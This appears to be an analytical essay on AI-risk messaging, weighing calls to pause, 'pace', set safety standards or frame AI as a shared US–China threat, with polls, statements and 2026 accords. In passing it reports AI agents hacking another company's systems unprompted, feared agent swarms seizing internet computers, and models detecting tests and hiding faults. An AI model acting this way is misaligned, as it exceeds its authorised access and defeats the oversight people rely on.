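The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter in March 2023, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers wouldn't agree. The signatories were trying to convince people both that continuing was dangerous and that stopping was possible.

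In April, Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk signed the letter, but he had already registered xAI as a company in early March, before it appeared, so it can't have given him the idea. His case shows that a signature commits nobody to anything. The leading companies may also suspect that a signatory who is starting his own AI company wants them to stop for six months so that he can catch up.

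The 2025 statement avoided part of this problem. Its signatories asked everyone to forgo something nobody had yet, so a developer who was behind had less to gain from the request. They also came from across American politics. But no head of a leading AI company signed it, though several had signed the extinction statement two years earlier.

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked voters about barring AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

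| Choice offered | Ban | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Yet in the same poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. If nobody can show that yet, this amounts to a ban on superintelligence. Some of the difference in support probably comes from the agree-or-disagree format, and the proposed ban would also have covered more systems. But campaigners might do better with "not until you can control it" than with "ban it", since the first gives developers something to do and puts the burden of proof on them.

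Karnofsky warned that shouting "AI development should be illegal!" could do more harm than good, if only because it would make people associate an important idea with being annoying. He also wrote that he would by default favour slowing everything down if it were possible.

A call to pause raises the question of who else will stop. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a pause by American companies would slow Chinese ones too, though most people assume they would carry on at the same speed and overtake the Americans. According to the article, Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and use chips smuggled from abroad, and they would lose some of this help if American companies slowed down. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow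 the Americans closely.

The article considers two policies:

- *Restricting what developers use.* The government could limit computing power or the use of AI to automate research. This would cost America part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in ability takes several times more computing power than the last. Suppose, for example, that each step takes ten times as much. A company that gave up half its computing power would fall back by only about a third of a step.
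- *Delaying releases.* If Chinese developers gain about six months from copying new American models, and American companies hold their models back for six months longer, the gap might hardly change. But the companies would keep building more capable models in private, so this wouldn't slow AI down.

These estimates come from one publication, and a complete halt would be a harsher test than either policy. Still, campaigners can use them to answer the question about China without relying on trust in China.

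Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. The first reason would no longer apply if every country stopped, so Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone relevant. This question is useful for anyone who objects to a pause because of China, since it shows whether they would still object if China paused too.

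### "Pace"

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies began using a milder word, "pacing." The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might improve faster than people could understand or control the results. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

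They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were trying to change beliefs about what is possible, and their request suits people who fear a race but don't believe anyone can leave it first. However, the request came with a forecast. An investor would find it valuable to know that more than a thousand insiders think AI may soon do AI research.

Two months later, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

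Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. That year's models had little ability to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. This argument has some merit, but the employees' statement suggests a reply. The world still lacked ways to verify and coordinate a slowdown in 2026, and people could have started working on those in 2023 without powerful models to study.

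The company heads responded much more warmly than they had in 2023. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would delay releases without slowing development.

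"Pace" may have succeeded where "pause" failed partly because pacing requires less. Amodei wrote that it doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had already compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He said the analogy was imperfect, mainly because the companies had no formal agreement. The analogy also shows why pacing would appeal to a company in the lead, and why a company that is catching up may suspect the leader of having asked for the slowdown.

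Both governments reacted with this kind of suspicion. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help America. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Later in September, Trump said America was "not going to be putting on brakes".

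The Chinese suspicion had some basis. Amodei said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wanted tighter limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment China could buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He presumably included this to reassure Americans, though it didn't win Trump over. Foreign officials read the same essay, and to them a promise that America will keep its lead means that their own countries are to stay behind.

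#### Did anything slow down?

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he said the company was using the time for safety and security. It had moved dozens of engineers to that work from capabilities, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if the safety work wasn't going well enough by January.

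The delay is a real sacrifice, and an unusual one because no accident forced it. It is also less than a quarter of what the signatories of the pause letter asked for, and it covers only one company. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, OpenAI is likely to find it hard to pace the technology at all, and harder still to get every leading developer to agree on how.

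The promise of outside evaluators has also weakened in practice. Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting evaluators in, but says the evaluators don't get the full access an employee has because the companies have intellectual property to hide. If he is right, outsiders still can't fully check whether a company is going as slowly as it claims.

Warnings about AI risk don't seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). On 19 November, two months after its chief executive called for a slower pace, the company went public and reportedly raised $81.3 billion, the most ever. The warning may not have attracted any of that money, since companies have to disclose risks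 in a prospectus and investors had Anthropic's revenue to consider, but it didn't prevent them from investing. xAI's $20 billion funding round, mentioned in Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, also suggests that a company can endorse pacing and keep raising money to build faster.

### Ordinary safety standards

Some advocates try to make AI safety sound unremarkable. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, from the organisation that published the extinction statement, advises people to start with shared values. Nobody wants a car that blows up or a medicine with unexpected side effects, and nobody would board a plane that hadn't been thoroughly tested. The message contains little about a prize or a rival. It presents AI as a product whose maker is responsible for it, and suggests a familiar remedy.

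The polling evidence for this approach is fairly strong, though it measures support for a policy, not the effect of a message. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred standards to a ban, a formal review "like new drugs" to a light touch (68% to 20%), and required reviews to voluntary ones (65% to 22%). The institute favours caution, but its questions included objections to most of the options.

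The side effect of comparing AI to a car is that the danger seems smaller. A faulty car kills the people in or near it, and its maker can recall the other cars with the same fault. Someone who thinks of AI this way may be satisfied with a certificate issued when a model is sold, which would do nothing about a model that escapes during training. Standards also take time to write, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

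The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, shows how a government that rejects a slowdown can still accept this message. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and stop them from hacking into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
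3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers training, which improves on a test at the point of sale. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor or single testing method. The accord has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

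None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. On the day he signed the accord, Trump also said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." He could do both because the message about standards didn't challenge his beliefs about the prize and the rival. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to the president's leadership. People can thus use a voluntary standard to argue that the problem is under control.

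Amodei now wants to use standards to slow AI development. The law he proposed in November would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. According to UA.News, companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could block a release. He thinks only a law can make every company comply.

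### A shared threat

The "Statement on AI Risk" comp
ares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who make these comparisons want listeners to see a rival country as a fellow victim. The comparison with pandemics does this well because no country gains from a pandemic. The comparison with nuclear war is riskier because governments that feared nuclear war still wanted nuclear weapons.

Eight days after the statement, Britain announced an international summit on AI safety, though the government may well have been planning it already. At the summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The mood had changed by a later summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance told delegates that worrying about safety wouldn't win the future of AI.

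In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines", things that no AI system should ever do or that nobody should ever use AI for. A red line is narrower than a general slowdown and easier to defend, because a country can promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons without giving up any commercial advantage. For the same reason, it may do little to slow AI down.

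American voters like international cooperation less than domestic rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55% supported coordinating standards with allies and 26% opposed it. The question was about allies, so it doesn't measure how many would accept an agreement with China.

The US and Chinese governments nevertheless agreed in May 2026 to hold a formal dialogue on AI, as Beijing confirmed to reporters (South China Morning Post, 2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other of incidents. The two announcements used almost the same words, except that the White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

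The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". On the day of the accord he ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead, and to propose a legal definition within 60 days. The two governments still agreed to talk, but the difference could cause trouble later. In official American usage, "superintelligence" now includes the chatbots that people already use. Trump has called it "almost completely good". Campaigners who ask Washington to prohibit superintelligence, as the signatories of the 2025 statement did, now seem to be asking for a ban on all AI. They would do better to spell out what they mean, for instance an AI far more capable than people that nobody knows how to control, and a treaty would have to do the same.

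Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents his account alongside one from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi says more broadly that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side put the agreement in a written statement. Xi and President Biden had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024.

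The message of a shared threat has so far led to a hotline, a series of meetings and a spoken promise that neither side can check. That is more than we would expect from the race narrative, but it is also compatible with continuing the race. Before the meeting, Bessent said that neither country should have any illusions about their differences over AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He later said America would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, though he added that "we have to watch it".

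Three days after the summit, Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Less than two years earlier, he had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war, and he still had strong commercial reasons to play the danger down. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared his essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Most of the other people in this history responded to warnings by wanting to go faster.

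### What Karnofsky would have people say

Karnofsky's advice spans these categories. He wanted people to spread messages that explain why rushing is bad for whoever rushes. Two of these messages matter most here.

The first framing is that AI could harm the people who build it. If an AI forms its own aims and can overpower humans, it doesn't matter whose side its makers were on. This makes the same point as "a race no one wins" without mentioning a race. Karnofsky worried that people would dismiss it as science fiction, so he wanted speakers to explain, step by step, how a system could develop dangerous aims.

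The second is that developers should have to show that a system is safe before deploying it. He imagined companies first publicly promising to submit to audits. New companies would then feel some pressure to do the same, since employees and investors might dislike a refusal, and governments could eventually turn the promises into laws and treaties.

A third message, which supports the first two, is that an AI may behave well in tests because it has learned to hide its faults. Karnofsky compared this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked unusually clean while the sport was cracking down on drugs. In 2023 he wrote that the AI systems of the day didn't really hide their faults. By 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues, the most advanced systems could often tell they were being tested and sometimes changed their behaviour.

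Together these messages make step 4 of his story much harder to take. A listener who wants to build AI learns that it could kill him too, that he must prove to somebody else that he is being careful, and why good test results may not be enough. The Center for AI Safety's guide covers part of this in two sentences, saying that AI will soon be far smarter than people and that there is a good chance nobody will be able to control it. These are close to Karnofsky's points (a) and (b), and the speaker makes them together, so the friend hears both before he can run off.

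Karnofsky's other suggestions carry more risk of encouraging a race. He wanted people to hear that research on controlling AI is admirable, and that AI companies may need to act in unusual ways, putting humanity ahead of profit. Both messages are reasonable, but Amodei's team at OpenAI built larger language models partly for safety research, and Anthropic's founders set out to be an unusual company. Karnofsky also thought a realistic picture of a world transformed by AI might make people hesitate, though he wasn't at all sure, and the same picture could excite them instead.

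Nobody has tested his list as a whole, and the long conversations he had in mind would be hard to reproduce in an online survey.

### One warning, three versions

Here is a warning of the kind that many people give:

> AI could soon be more powerful than any technology in history. It could also be extremely dangerous, and our country isn't ready.

The versions below are illustrations, and nobody has tested them.

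> *Version A.* Several companies are trying to build an AI that can outthink people, and none of them knows how to control it. If one succeeds, its own staff will be in as much danger as everybody else.

> *Version B.* In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers, though nobody had told them to. An AI company should have to show that it can control a more powerful system before training one, just as a drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

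> *Version C.* Neither America nor China knows how to control an AI much smarter than people. Both would be safer if they agreed not to build one and let inspectors check.

| | Prize | Rival | Danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Enormous, and perhaps close | Unnamed, but "our country" suggests one | Vague | Get ready, which could mean build it first |
| Version A | Worthless to whoever gets it | Beside the point | The builders lose control | Don't build it yet, though nobody says who would enforce this |
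| Version B | Hardly mentioned | Absent | AI does harm that nobody ordered | Proof of control before training |
| Version C | Worthless to both countries | In the same danger | Both countries lose control | An agreement with inspections |

Version A would suit an engineer who is thinking of joining an AI developer, but he may decide that he could be the first to work out how to control the technology. Version B would suit a legislator, though the speaker needs an answer ready for when somebody brings up China. Version B also says that AI can break into a company's computers by itself, and a general who hears this may want that capability as soon as possible. Version C includes an answer about China, but it has to name the rival, and a listener who doubts that inspections would work may remember only that the technology is powerful and that a foreign country may be building it.
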